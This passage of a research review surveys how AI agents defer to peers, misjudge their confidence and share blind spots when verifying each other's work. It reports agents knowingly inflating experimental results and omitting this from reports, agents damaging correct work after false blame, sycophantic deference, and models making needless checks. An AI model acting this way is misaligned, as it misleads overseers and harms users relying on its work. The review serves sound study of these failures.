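Whether RLHF makes a model more or less sycophantic depends on the rewards. Shapira and colleagues generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each question and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreeing answers scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Picking the highest-scoring of many answers made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less so on the others. A model that had gone through RLHF was also more sycophantic than the version that had only imitated examples, a comparison missing from Kumarappan and Mujoo's study. These experiments concern users' claims, but if the same holds for claims from other agents, unbiased approval data would stop RLHF from amplifying deference without removing any deference the base model had already learned.

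### Message channels, consensus and one dissenter

Builders have more control over how other agents' views reach the approver. Stating that the peers agree has a large effect. When a user's message included three unnamed "perspectives" arguing for the wrong answer, 35.75% of Llama's answers flipped. Adding one line saying that all three agreed raised this to 81%. An implausibly high count had less effect, with "100 out of 100 sources" flipping 64.75% of answers, compared with 82.25% for "3 out of 3 sources".

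The channel through which an argument arrives can matter more than its quality. Kumarappan and Mujoo had the peers write deliberately weak, almost nonsensical arguments. These flipped 30.25% of answers when placed in a user's message, less than half the rate for persuasive arguments, but 99.75% when placed in a tool result. This is worrying for pipelines because agents currently work together efficiently when they treat one another as tools, as Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) explains. The approver in the online shop may well receive the reviewer's verdict as a tool result, the channel in which Llama is least critical.

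One peer with the right answer made a large difference in every channel. The table shows how many of Llama's answers flipped when all three peers were wrong and when one of them supported the right answer.

| Channel | All three wrong | One argues for the right answer | One only states the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's message | 76% | 5% | 13% |
| Model's own earlier output | 98% | 25% | 35% |
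| Tool result | 98% | 44% | 55% |

The dissenter's argument reduced flips by 54 to 73 percentage points. Stating the right answer without an argument achieved 80% to 90% of that reduction, so most of the benefit came from hearing the answer, not the reasoning. When the peers' opinions appeared in a user's message, Llama gave way mainly when they were unanimous. With three peers wrong and one right, it flipped 12.75% of the time. The rate rose to 60.25% when the same four opinions appeared as Llama's own earlier output, and to 76.75% when they appeared as a tool result.

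Llama could already answer all 400 questions, so the dissenter was supporting an answer the model already favoured. *One Axis, No Brake* (Hu, 2026) studied groups of agents revising one another's answers, including groups in which most agents started out wrong. In those groups, the majority outvoted a correct minority 71% to 100% of the time, although each estimate is based on only 5 to 21 questions. A dissenter seems to be much better at helping agents keep right answers than at persuading agents who start out wrong.

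The rates also depend heavily on the model and the set-up. The message that flipped 75.75% of Llama's answers flipped 87.2% of Mistral's, 15.2% of Gemma's and 8.3% of Qwen2.5-7B's. But in the experiment by Qu and colleagues, unanimous peers misled this same Qwen model more easily than any other. They included questions on which the model was unsure and asked it to reconsider an answer it had already given. A low score on one test of deference is therefore poor evidence that a model will resist its peers elsewhere.

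### Why a scepticism setting blocks good corrections too

Telling the approver to be sceptical can reduce deference, but the effect depends on how the wrong answer is presented. Kumarappan and Mujoo tried five such instructions. The best one told Llama to be sceptical of claims about what other models or sources had said and to verify them by its own reasoning. It cut flips from 75.75% to 10.75%. When the prompt asserted the wrong answer without mentioning peers, the same instruction only cut flips from 64% to 50.25%. The test could not show how many useful corrections the instruction would block, because Llama had no wrong answers to correct.

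Hu explains why this drawback is hard to avoid. If the approver follows the reviewer and switches from rejecting a fix to accepting it, the switch is harmful exactly when the original rejection was right. A filter that blocks only harmful switches therefore has to identify which of the approver's original verdicts were right, and a system that could do that would hardly need the reviewer. This is true by definition, whether the filter uses stated confidence, internal activity or anything else available when the agent decides.

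How much it matters depends on how well models can tell when they are right. Hu measures this with AUROC, the chance that a signal ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect knowledge scores 1. Across six families of open models, the best available signals scored between 0.64 and 0.89. A filter set to catch about 95% of harmful revisions also blocked most of the beneficial ones. A classifier trained on the models' written reasons for revising did no better than chance.

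Hu also adjusted the models' internal activity along the direction most associated with being correct. Within the range Hu considers usable, this changed how often the models revised, but harmful and beneficial revisions rose and fell together. In a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, a much stronger adjustment cut harmful revisions to 35% of their original rate and beneficial ones to 69%. Hu does not count this as a solution because it lost so many beneficial revisions, and the effect did not appear in Llama.

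Hu's definition is too generous because it counts every change from a wrong answer as beneficial, even if the new answer is also wrong. Qu and colleagues found that when six peers agreed on a wrong answer, 56.8% of initially wrong answers changed to that one. So, at least when there are more than two options, knowing that the approver's first answer was wrong is not enough to justify adopting the peers' answer.

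Qu and colleagues also tested a mild form of scepticism, in which the model reconsidered its answer once more after hearing from its peers. This cut harmful revisions from 63.9% to 41.2% when the peers were all wrong, but it also cut beneficial revisions from 52.7% to 33.4% when they were all right. The model mostly went back to its first answer. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced harmful revisions to 36.5% when the peers were all wrong, but it also made the models less likely to accept correct answers.

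Whether such a trade is worthwhile depends on how reliable the peers are. Suppose the approver alone would judge 800 of 1,000 fixes correctly. Several reviewers are unanimously wrong about 80 of those 800, and unanimously right about 140 of the 200 that the approver misjudges. At the rates above, reconsidering would save about 18 correct verdicts but lose about 27 corrections. If the reviewers were instead unanimously wrong about 160 of the 800, reconsidering would save about 36 correct verdicts and still lose about 27 corrections, so it would be worth doing. General scepticism can therefore improve average accuracy if peers are unreliable enough, but no single level of scepticism is right for both groups of reviewers.

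Training can do better than a setting. *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion* (2024) compared models trained only to resist misleading persuasion, only to accept helpful persuasion, or on a mixture of the two. Training on one kind alone made the model worse at the other, and only the mixture consistently improved both. Hu's argument concerns what a filter can do with the knowledge a model already has, so this result doesn't contradict it.

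### Trusting too much and trusting too little

Anthropic's experiments show the same conflict in stronger models. In one, an agent made 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it could not observe. Four scripted scouts sent it overlapping reports, and one scout lied at a fixed rate. The agent received no warning that a source might be unreliable but could notice when a report contradicted the others. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5 still chose well about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%.

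In the other experiment, agents had to trust facts that only one of them held. Four agents discussed two options, such as two job candidates, and then voted. The facts they all shared favoured the worse option, and the facts that favoured the better one were scattered among individual agents. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose the better option in about 85% of 400 discussions. Groups of the other models did so in 17% to 36%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A single agent given all the facts almost always chose correctly, so the models could weigh the evidence once they had it. It is unclear from the scores whether agents failed to mention their private facts or mentioned them and were ignored.

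An agent that discounts any report its peers don't share would catch more lies but lose more of these decisive facts. Anthropic therefore argues that simply making agents more trusting or more suspicious would fix one problem by worsening the other. This is right for a given level of ability, but Mythos 5 did best on both tests. A change in how much it trusts its peers could not achieve that alone, so better models can improve on both tests at once.

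Caution also has drawbacks. *Can LLMs Trust Appropriately?* (Chu and Huang, 2026) presents 324 scenarios in which a model decides three times whether to rely on a partner, check its work, help it or take over. The rules specify how the partner behaves and what each action costs, so the best choice can be calculated exactly. GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, chose optimally at all three stages in 96.9% of the scenarios. The six other models did so in 56.5% to 81.5%.

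Many of their mistakes were unnecessary checks. In 32 scenarios where checking first cost more than it was worth, Claude Sonnet 5 checked in 29 and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 26. Of the 108 unnecessary checks by all the models, 61 would have been worthless even if free, because no result could have improved a later decision. In a scenario about contracts, Sonnet and Gemini sensibly chose a stricter contract after a partner failed than after it succeeded, but both contracts were stricter than the record justified.

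### Damaging correct work after a false accusation

Besides letting bad work through, deference can destroy good work when an author agent believes a reviewer that wrongly calls it broken. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 365 tasks and 14 recent models running in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. In every scored run, the agent's work was correct, but the agent then encountered a false claim, in a message, a file or elsewhere in the environment, that the work had caused a later problem. The workspace contained evidence supporting the work, but the fact that would refute the claim was on a system the agent could not reach. The right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence.

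The models damaged the correct work in between 12.5% of runs (Claude Sonnet 5) and 60.06% (MiniMax-M2.7). Mao and colleagues measured damage by replaying later events on the final state, such as 60 attempts to open a secure connection to a website. In that task, an infrastructure leader blamed the site's security certificate for a fault. GPT-5.6 Sol recognised that no replacement existed and that removing the certificate would disable secure connections, but removed it anyway.

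Stronger models often failed in this way even when they had the evidence. Claude Opus 5 damaged the work in 19.7% of runs, and in more than half of those it had cited the supporting evidence before making the change. Qwen-3.5-9B, a much smaller model, damaged the work in 60% of runs and nearly always accepted the blame first. The location of the accusation also mattered. When it was in the project's own background files, models accepted it and made a damaging edit in 39.7% of runs.

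Given these results, making reviewers more suspicious is a risky way to solve the approver's problem. Human developers can ignore false alarms, but a deferential author agent may act on each one and break working code. The study doesn't show how large this risk is in ordinary pipelines, because all its accusations were false, so an agent that refused every request to change its work would have had a perfect score.

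The study's most relevant remedy has the same limitation. It is a written rule that agents must present new, checkable evidence from the workspace before they undo verified work. For GPT-5.6 Sol and MiniMax-M3, tested in four agent tools, the rule cut the share of damaging runs from 41.9% to 13.2%. Requiring evidence is better than telling an agent to trust its peers less. But the tasks contained no valid evidence for the accusations, so the study could not measure how often the rule would block a justified correction.

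### Can agents learn whom to trust?

Hu's limit would matter less if models became much better at knowing when they are right. In Hu's tests of Qwen2.5 models, this ability improved from 1.5 billion to 7 billion parameters and then levelled off, with an AUROC of about 0.8 on science questions even at 72 billion. Models trained to reason at length scored 0.64 to 0.73, and sampling more answers did not help. Hu estimates that a filter would need an AUROC of about 0.96 to stop groups that start mostly wrong from settling on a wrong answer. But Hu tested only open models well behind the current frontier, and Anthropic's results suggest that frontier models have improved. An approver can also run the code, which gives it information that neither its own confidence nor its peers' opinions contain.

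Trust could instead depend on the source. Models already treat sources differently, but often for bad reasons, such as the channel a message arrives through or the sender's job title. When Qu and colleagues increased the number of peers with titles such as "team leader" from one to five, models switched to those peers' answer about 30 percentage points more often if it was right and 28 points more often if it was wrong.

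A track record is a better reason to trust someone. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) gave small models five earlier rounds of answers from two peers, one always right and the other always wrong. They rewarded the models for correct final answers, then swapped the peers' roles in the final test. Models that had learned to trust the reliable peer should have done much worse after the swap. When the peers' reasoning was visible, accuracy changed by only a few points, so the models had mostly ignored the track records. They had not learned to work independently either, since accuracy fell from around 85% to between 20% and 49% when both peers were wrong.

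Zhou and colleagues got better results by splitting the decision into two steps. The model first sees only the history and writes down how reliable each peer is. It then sees the new question, the peers' answers and its own assessment, but not the history. Without extra training, this raised accuracy by 7 to 11 points when the peers' reasoning was visible. With training that also rewarded the model for naming the reliable peer, a 4-billion-parameter model beat a 30-billion-parameter one that had no access to the history. But few real peers are always right or always wrong, and a reviewer with an excellent record on payment bugs may be poor at security. An agent that relies on reputation will also accept a trusted peer's rare mistakes.

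Even a model that reasons well about trust may not act on that reasoning. GPT-5.6 Sol was nearly perfect when Chu and Huang told it how reliable its partners were and the consequences of mistakes, but it damaged correct work in 48.2% of runs when Mao and colleagues had someone blame it. The tasks differ in many ways, but the contrast fits Anthropic's view that current models understand that consensus is not proof and that sources have their own incentives, yet tend not to act on this unless prompted.

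## Overconfidence in judging finished work

An approver has to judge how likely the fix is to work even if it never sees the reviewer's verdict, and agents usually overestimate this probability. An agent is overconfident when its stated probability of success is higher than the actual success rate. For example, an approver that expects 80% of fixes to work when only 50% do is overconfident by 30 percentage points.

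### Calibration and discrimination

An agent can be well calibrated but poor at discrimination, or the reverse. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the work is correct. Discrimination is how well its confidence separates correct work from incorrect work, regardless of how high that confidence is on average.

Suppose 35 of 100 fixes work, and one reviewer gives every fix a 35% chance of working. This reviewer is perfectly calibrated but useless as a filter, because any threshold will accept all the fixes or none of them. A second reviewer gives 95% to every fix that works and 85% to every fix that doesn't. Its average estimate is 88.5%, which is 53.5 points too high, but a threshold of 90% would accept exactly the 35 fixes that work.

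Expected calibration error (ECE) groups predictions by stated confidence and averages the gap between stated and actual success rates, weighting each group by its size. It is 0 for the first reviewer and 0.57 for the second. AUROC measures discrimination, and Hu used it to test how well models' confidence separates their right answers from their wrong ones. AUROC is 0.5 for the first reviewer and 1 for the second.

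Overconfidence alone is easy to correct. With a record of past verdicts and their outcomes, the owner can raise the threshold for accepting a fix or replace the reviewer's 95% with the share of fixes scored 95% that proved right. Poor discrimination between right and wrong fixes is much worse. If both get the same spread of scores, every threshold accepts the same share of each, so the accepted fixes are no more likely to be right than the full set. Sending only the doubtful fixes to a person would not help either, because they would be no more likely to be wrong than the rest.

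### Estimates before, during and after the work

*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) measured both properties on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of software repairs that change an average of 107 lines across four files. The coding agents ran on GPT-5.2-Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. For each task, other agents built on the same model estimated the chance of success. One saw only the task and the existing code. Another followed the work and gave estimates a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through. A third saw the finished patch (the set of code changes). The agents that judged finished patches could read and search the code but, unlike many real reviewers, could not run tests.

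The table gives the average estimate for each model, with the AUROC in brackets. The last column shows results for agents prompted to look for bugs before giving their estimates.

| Model | Actual success | Before the work | After the work | After looking for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 70% (0.62) | 73% (0.58) | 61% (0.55) |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% (0.53) | 77% (0.51) | 62% (0.57) |
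| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% (0.64) | 61% (0.55) | 47% (0.64) |

Every average estimate was far too high, and agents overrated failed work much more often than they underrated successful work. Across all models and methods, they gave at least a 70% chance of success to 62% of the work that failed, but less than a 30% chance to only 11% of the work that succeeded. In ordinary reviews of finished patches, a gate that accepted every patch rated at 70% or more would have accepted 72% of the patches that failed.

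Reading the finished patch also brought no visible improvement in discrimination, which is a problem for a verification agent because its whole job is to read patches. AUROC was lower after the work than before it for all three models, although the agent judging afterward had strictly more information. This is weak evidence that seeing the patch made discrimination worse, because the 95% confidence intervals are very wide. Claude's ran from 0.49 to 0.78 before the work and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. The agreement between the models adds little, since all three would move in the same direction one time in four by chance.

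Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking patch draws attention away from how hard the task was. One task was to add a dark-mode setting to a web browser. Before the work began, the agent estimated a 45% chance of success, because the agent writing the patch would have to know the exact name of an option in the underlying browser engine without being able to look it up. After seeing a patch whose logic looked sound, the reviewing agent estimated an 82% chance, but the patch failed.

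While the work was under way, by contrast, average confidence fell between the first and last checkpoints, from 67% to 47% for GPT, from 87% to 67% for Gemini and from 58% to 17% for Claude. Average confidence in successful runs stayed within 5 points of that in failed runs, so the drop was little evidence that an agent had noticed its work going badly. Claude's confidence fell slightly further in the runs that succeeded. GPT's calibration error improved from 0.32 to 0.19 because its estimates drifted down towards the actual success rate. Its AUROC, which measures how well its estimates separated successful runs from failed ones, stayed at 0.53. Only Gemini got better at telling them apart, with its AUROC rising from 0.49 to 0.64. A rule that stopped work whenever confidence dropped would have ended many GPT and Claude runs that went on to succeed.

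### Asking for bugs instead of confirmation

A reviewer that sets out to confirm a patch can stop once it looks reasonable, while one that sets out to find bugs has a reason to keep reading. For example, one patch for OpenLibrary, an online book catalogue, was meant to make search results include a book's identifier from another digital library, Project Runeberg. The patch added this identifier to the list of fields that the catalogue fetches by default. The ordinary reviewer saw that the change followed the pattern used for other libraries and gave it an 85% chance of being correct.

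The bug-seeking reviewer followed the data one step further. After the search engine returns a record, a function called `get_doc` builds the response that the user receives. This function left out the new identifier, so the catalogue would fetch it but never show it to the user. The reviewer gave the patch a 25% chance of success, and it failed. The fault was in code that the author agent had not touched, so a reviewer that looks only at the changed line cannot see it.

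Looking for bugs doesn't always work so well. For another failed patch, confidence rose from 72% before the work to 92% after it, and the reviewer looking for bugs was still 85% confident that the patch worked.

On average, the bug-finding prompt reduced overconfidence by 13 to 15 points. It also reduced the share of failed patches rated at 70% or more from 72% to 45%. If 70% were the threshold for accepting a patch, this would greatly lower the false-accept rate, but a reviewer could get the same result by lowering every estimate, and would then also reject more good patches.

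That seems to be what happened with GPT, whose estimates fell by 11 points on patches that worked and 12 points on patches that failed. Kaddour and colleagues found that fitting a simple correction to GPT's ordinary estimates gave a calibration error of 0.01, compared with 0.30 from looking for bugs. But with an AUROC of 0.58, the corrected estimates must be close to 35% for nearly every patch, which makes GPT much like the calibrated but useless reviewer above.

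The prompt may have helped the other two models tell failed patches from working ones. Gemini's estimates fell by 18 points on failed patches and 5 on working ones, and Claude's fell by 16 and 8. But a gap this large between failed and working patches would arise by chance about 18% of the time for Gemini and 9% for Claude, so 100 tasks were too few to show whether the effect was real. The prompt also more than doubled the cost of a review, from $0.23 to $0.52, which is worth paying if it catches bugs like the one in OpenLibrary but not if it only lowers every estimate by 11 points.

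Combining the estimates made before and after the work also improved either calibration or discrimination at the expense of the other. Taking the lower estimate reduced GPT's calibration error from 0.42 to 0.32. Taking the higher one gave the best discrimination in the study for both GPT (0.68) and Claude (0.65), but made both models more overconfident than they were with either estimate alone.

### Do models favour their own work?

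Each reviewer in these tests judged patches by its own model, but favouritism cannot be the main cause of the high estimates. Kaddour and colleagues had GPT and Gemini judge each other's patches on 25 tasks, and each was overconfident about the other's patches as well as its own. The two reviewers also both rated GPT's patches higher. GPT's average estimate was 74% for its own patches and 51% for Gemini's, while Gemini's was 91% for GPT's patches and 72% for its own. They may have noticed better work, since GPT's patches succeeded more often across the full 100 tasks.

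Larger studies also find that AI judges do not consistently favour their own output. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) found that, of 20 models, eight favoured their own output, nine were biased against it and three were close to neutral. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that a judge can also seem to favour its own answers because it is unsure which answer is right. When the study compared judges with others of similar ability, measured self-preference on a set of mathematics problems fell by almost 99% on average, but 7 of the 11 models still showed a significant preference for their own answers on multiple-choice questions.

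Models may also favour model-written text in general. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) found that judges had no detectable extra preference for their own model's text. If models share this general preference, a reviewer from a different company would have it too. Even without favouritism, a model can accept its own errors by repeating the reasoning that produced them.

### Newer models

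The models that Kaddour and colleagues tested are about a year old. Calibration on single questions has improved since their predecessors. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) reports a calibration error of 0.169 for Claude Sonnet 4, 0.110 for Sonnet 4.5 and 0.096 for Sonnet 4.6. Claude Opus 4.6 had an error of 0.069, close to the one human tester's 0.053. But good calibration on questions doesn't carry over to finished work. Opus 4.5 had an error of 0.141 on these questions and 0.37 when it reviewed patches, although the patches were also much harder to get right.

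Results for agents are more mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (September 2026) audited agents that answer questions by looking up evidence. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated, but became mildly overconfident when the relevant evidence was buried among other material. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that agents on long, specialised tasks still overestimated their scores on average.

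*AgentTime* (2026) asked agents to predict how their programs would score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overrated themselves by about 20 points on average, and their predictions had little to do with how well each task had gone. But Claude Opus 5 usually underrated itself, typically by more than 10 points. For example, it predicted 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%. The older models made their predictions in the same turn as the work, while Opus 5 made its predictions in a separate turn, which may explain some of the difference. On one very hard task, two models recognised that the work had gone badly but still predicted scores of around 70%, when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%.

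A less confident model isn't necessarily a better reviewer. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026), a study of coding agents, measured how often ten recent models accepted wrong work and rejected correct work. The table shows how often models accepted correct work instead of how often they rejected it. It also shows what share of the accepted work would be correct if half of the work under review were correct.

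| Reviewer | False-accept rate | True-accept rate | Share right after the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 77.0% | 92.2% | 54.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.9% | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| GPT-5.6 | 54.9% | 58.5% | 51.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 40.4% | 41.6% | 50.7% |

Neither GPT-6 Astra nor Fable 5 separates right work from wrong much better than a coin toss. Astra is stricter than Fable 5 mostly because it sets a higher threshold for approval. Opus 5.5 was the best of the ten models, but its approval multiplies the odds that work is right by only 1.2, compared with 3.3 for the reviewer in the online shop. Anthropic's models have made some progress. The gap between how often they approve right work and how often they approve wrong work grew from 3 points in Opus 4.8 to 8 in Opus 5 and 15 in Opus 5.5. The GPT models show no such trend.

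Discrimination is better on some other tasks. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) found that agents' confidence was too high under three different methods of asking for it, but still useful for ranking. In *Last Step Matters* (2026), agents halfway through long web searches were 77% confident on average and succeeded 31% of the time. Their confidence predicted the outcome poorly until near the end of the search, then much better. Perhaps a search agent can tell whether it has found the page it needs, whereas a patch can look finished without working.

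AI agents sometimes knowingly inflate their results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol had to invent a better method for training models. Both repeated nearly identical training runs until random variation made a useless change look good, and their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 mentioned the repeats only in passing, and Sol left them out of its report. Making the author agents better calibrated would not solve this problem, because they already knew their results were weaker than they looked. A verification agent that reads only the report would have little chance of detecting the inflation.

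*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an error that looks more like a genuine misjudgement. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their token limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

### Training agents to predict failure

The easiest way to try to improve a model's calibration is to warn it that it tends to be overconfident. *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) reports that new prompts, which include a statement that the model has been consistently overconfident in the past, improved calibration in every GPT, Claude and Gemini model tested. The models' confidence estimates also became more spread out. As with GPT's search for bugs, though, better calibration alone doesn't make a judge better at telling correct work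 from incorrect work.

Training can give a model a reason to report its real chances. Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, had a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model state its confidence at every step of a task. Once the attempt had ended, each estimate earned the reward

$$r = 1 - (c - Y)^2$$

where $c$ is the stated confidence and $Y$ is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 if it failed. The best policy under this rule is to state the true probability. An agent with a 35% chance of success earns 0.77 on average if it states 35%, and only 0.47 if it states 90%.

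On simulated household tasks, training with this kind of reward cut calibration error from 0.42 to below 0.12 without making the agent worse at the tasks. Discrimination in the first few steps improved less. AUROC rose by 0.05 to 0.10, compared with 0.02 for a version trained only to state its confidence in the right format.

Hathidara also separated two skills that a single AUROC combines. The trained agent could recognise from its first step which tasks it was likely to fail, but it was much less able to tell a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. The second skill matters when a gate sends work back for revision. A reviewer that has learned that payment bugs are hard can reasonably doubt every fix to the payment page, but it can't use that knowledge to judge whether the second version of a fix is better than the first.

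The agent was also small and judged its own progress on simple simulated tasks. It is unclear how much the same training would help a frontier model that reviews another agent's code.

### How confidence changes during debate

Exchanges between agents could in principle correct overconfidence, because each agent receives objections to its answer. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) tested this with debates that exactly one side could win. The two sides' estimates of their own chances should therefore average 50%, so overconfidence can be detected without knowing which side is right. Models debating a different model put their chances at 73% on average after the opening speeches and 83% after the closing ones. When models debated a copy of themselves, the average rose from 64% to 75%. When they were told their chance was 50%, their average estimate still rose from 50% to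 57%.

The same thing happens when agents are trying to agree. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026), confidence rose by 10.5 points in discussions that ended with a wrong answer and 5.5 points in those that ended with a right one. This may be partly because the groups that were right started out more confident and had less room to rise. But the groups that were wrong finished at nearly 90% confidence, so high confidence at the end of a discussion is weak evidence that the answer is right.

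Debate seems to mostly preserve agents' initial confidence. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), second-round confidence correlated at 0.69 with first-round confidence, but at only 0.10 with being right. AUROC improved slightly, from 0.535 to 0.606, but answers given with at least 90% confidence were right only about 58% of the time, less often than answers given with 60% to 70% confidence.

This weakens the case for having agents share their confidence and give more weight to the surer ones. *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate* (2026) proves that, in a simplified model of debate, such weighting makes average belief in the right answer rise from round to round rather than stay flat. The proof requires more confident answers to be right more often, though it doesn't require agents to be calibrated.

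Weighting votes by confidence helps little when agents are almost as confident in wrong answers as in right ones, which is often the case. Among the GPT-4o copies that Hao and colleagues studied, stated confidence before debate averaged 99.5% for right answers and 97.2% for wrong ones. If votes counted in proportion to confidence, a typical right answer would outweigh a typical wrong one by about 2%, so two wrong agents would still outvote one that was right. Bertalanič and Fortuna found that debate narrowed the gap more than having agents revise their answers alone. In more than half of their Qwen and Ministral teams, all ten agents reported exactly the same confidence, so weighting their votes would have no effect.

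## Checks that share the author's blind spots

A verification agent can judge independently, state accurate probabilities and still miss important errors. Suppose the approver in the online shop never sees the reviewer's verdict. The reviewer accepts 150 of the 500 wrong fixes because they contain a kind of mistake it doesn't recognise, such as code that fails only when two customers pay at the same moment. If the approver doesn't recognise that mistake either, it accepts the same 150 and catches none of the errors the reviewer missed. This can happen even if the approver is perfectly calibrated, because its probabilities can be accurate on average without separating the wrong fixes from the right ones.

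Two agents' errors are correlated when both agents make or miss errors on the same items more often than they would by chance. A blind spot is the extreme case, a kind of error that the author makes and the verification agent reliably misses.

### Different models, same wrong answers

Agents that run on different models can still make the same errors. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers that models from many companies gave to the same multiple-choice questions. Good models often agree because both are right, so the researchers looked only at questions that both models in a pair got wrong, and counted how often the two chose the same wrong answer. Among 71 models on HELM, a Stanford leaderboard, pairs did so 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Among 349 models on a Hugging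 Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

On the Hugging Face questions, pairs of models from the same company agreed more often, by about 7 percentage points, and pairs with the same base architecture by about 8. But accurate models also agreed more with one another, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Using a reviewer from another company may therefore provide less independence as models improve.

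Some of this agreement may not come from shared flaws in the models. A few wrong options are probably tempting to anyone, and a mistake in the answer key would make the best models agree on an answer marked wrong. Tempting options harm a gate as much as shared flaws do, but mistakes in the key would make the problem look worse than it is. In the study, 20 models also rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions, which is closer to a reviewer's task, and their differences from human ratings were correlated too.

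Kim and colleagues then used each judge model's own answers as the key for marking other models. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked a wrong answer as right whenever it had given the same one. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked their right answers as wrong on questions it had got wrong itself. These judges only compared answers, so the effect may differ for an agent that reads or runs code.

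### Accepting one's own mistakes

The author and checker should share the most blind spots when they are the same model. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested self-checking in six small open models that answer questions about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh context, judged whether the answer was correct. On average, the models accepted 71.0% of their wrong answers.

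That could mean that these models accept nearly everything. So the study had every model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model had written them. All six were more likely to accept their own errors, even after a statistical model accounted for how lenient each verifier was and how plausible each author's errors were. The odds that a model accepted a wrong answer were 2.32 to 8.53 times as high when the answer was its own. For example, a verifier that accepts 60% of comparable errors by other models would accept 78% of its own at the low end of that range and 93% at the high end.

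Another experiment points to shared reasoning, although the models may have recognised their own style. When models answered a question again without seeing their first wrong answer, they gave the same or a compatible wrong answer in 79.0% of cases. Some of this repetition is unavoidable, because many questions about medical images have yes-or-no answers, so a second wrong answer has to match the first. Because of the repetition, solving the problem again and comparing the results accepted 83% to 95% of wrong answers, depending on the dataset, and was a worse filter than asking whether the answer was right.

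Jin and colleagues got better results by making the check more specific. The model named a visual detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from a rival, looked for that detail without seeing either answer, and only then decided which answer it supported. The averages imply that this procedure accepted about 40% of wrong answers and 62% of right ones, compared with 73% and 84% for the ordinary check in the same test. Acceptance therefore multiplies the odds that an answer is right by about 1.6, instead of 1.15 with the ordinary check. The more specific check is still weak, and it rejects far more right answers.

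The exact rates are unlikely to carry over to frontier models reviewing code. The models tested were small, and the same paper found false-accept rates 22 to 34 points higher on medical questions than on general ones. The comparison between a model's own errors and other models' errors is more likely to hold elsewhere, because it doesn't depend on how lenient the models are overall.

Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, measured a related reluctance to correct one's own text. Tsui planted the same error either in a user's message or in the model's own unfinished reply, and counted how often the model still reached the right answer. The blind spot is

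$$1 - \frac{\text{accuracy when the error is in the model's own reply}}{\text{accuracy when the error is in the user's message}}$$

and averaged 64.5% over 14 open models that were not trained to reason at length. A model that recovers from 80% of the errors in a user's message but only 28.4% of those in its own reply has a blind spot of this size. The figure does not mean that 64.5% of a model's own errors survive self-checking, although Han (2026), in *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses*, cites it that way. Tsui says explicitly that it is not an estimate of how often deployed models fail to correct themselves.

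Tsui's results on errors that models made naturally are more informative for pipelines. When a model saw its own uncorrected errors presented as someone else's, it caught only 4.3% to 10.8% of them. Passing work to a second copy of the model that wrote it should therefore help a little but leave most of the errors in place, perhaps because neither copy knows enough to recognize them.

The reluctance itself seems easier to fix. Adding the word "Wait" after the planted error reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, and models trained to reason at length had little or none of it. Tsui attributes the difference to reasoning examples in training, which contain many corrections, whereas ordinary examples rarely show anyone correcting a mistake. Frontier agents now usually reason at length, so their bigger problem is probably errors they can't recognise anywhere, rather than errors they overlook only in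 their own text.

A check can also have a larger blind spot because the author is more capable. Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots*, kept GPT-4o-mini as the verifier of school mathematics and varied the size of the Qwen model that wrote the solutions. The share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepted rose from 12% for an author with half a billion parameters to 55% for one with 14 billion, then levelled off. Better authors make fewer errors, but their remaining errors are harder to spot, even for a verifier with unrelated training.

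A stronger verifier solved most of this problem. On harder mathematics, replacing GPT-4o-mini with GPT-4.1 cut the false-accept rate from 42% to about 5%. But GPT-4.1 rejected 46% of answers when only 39% were wrong, which implies that it rejected about 15% of the correct ones.

### Nine judges, two votes

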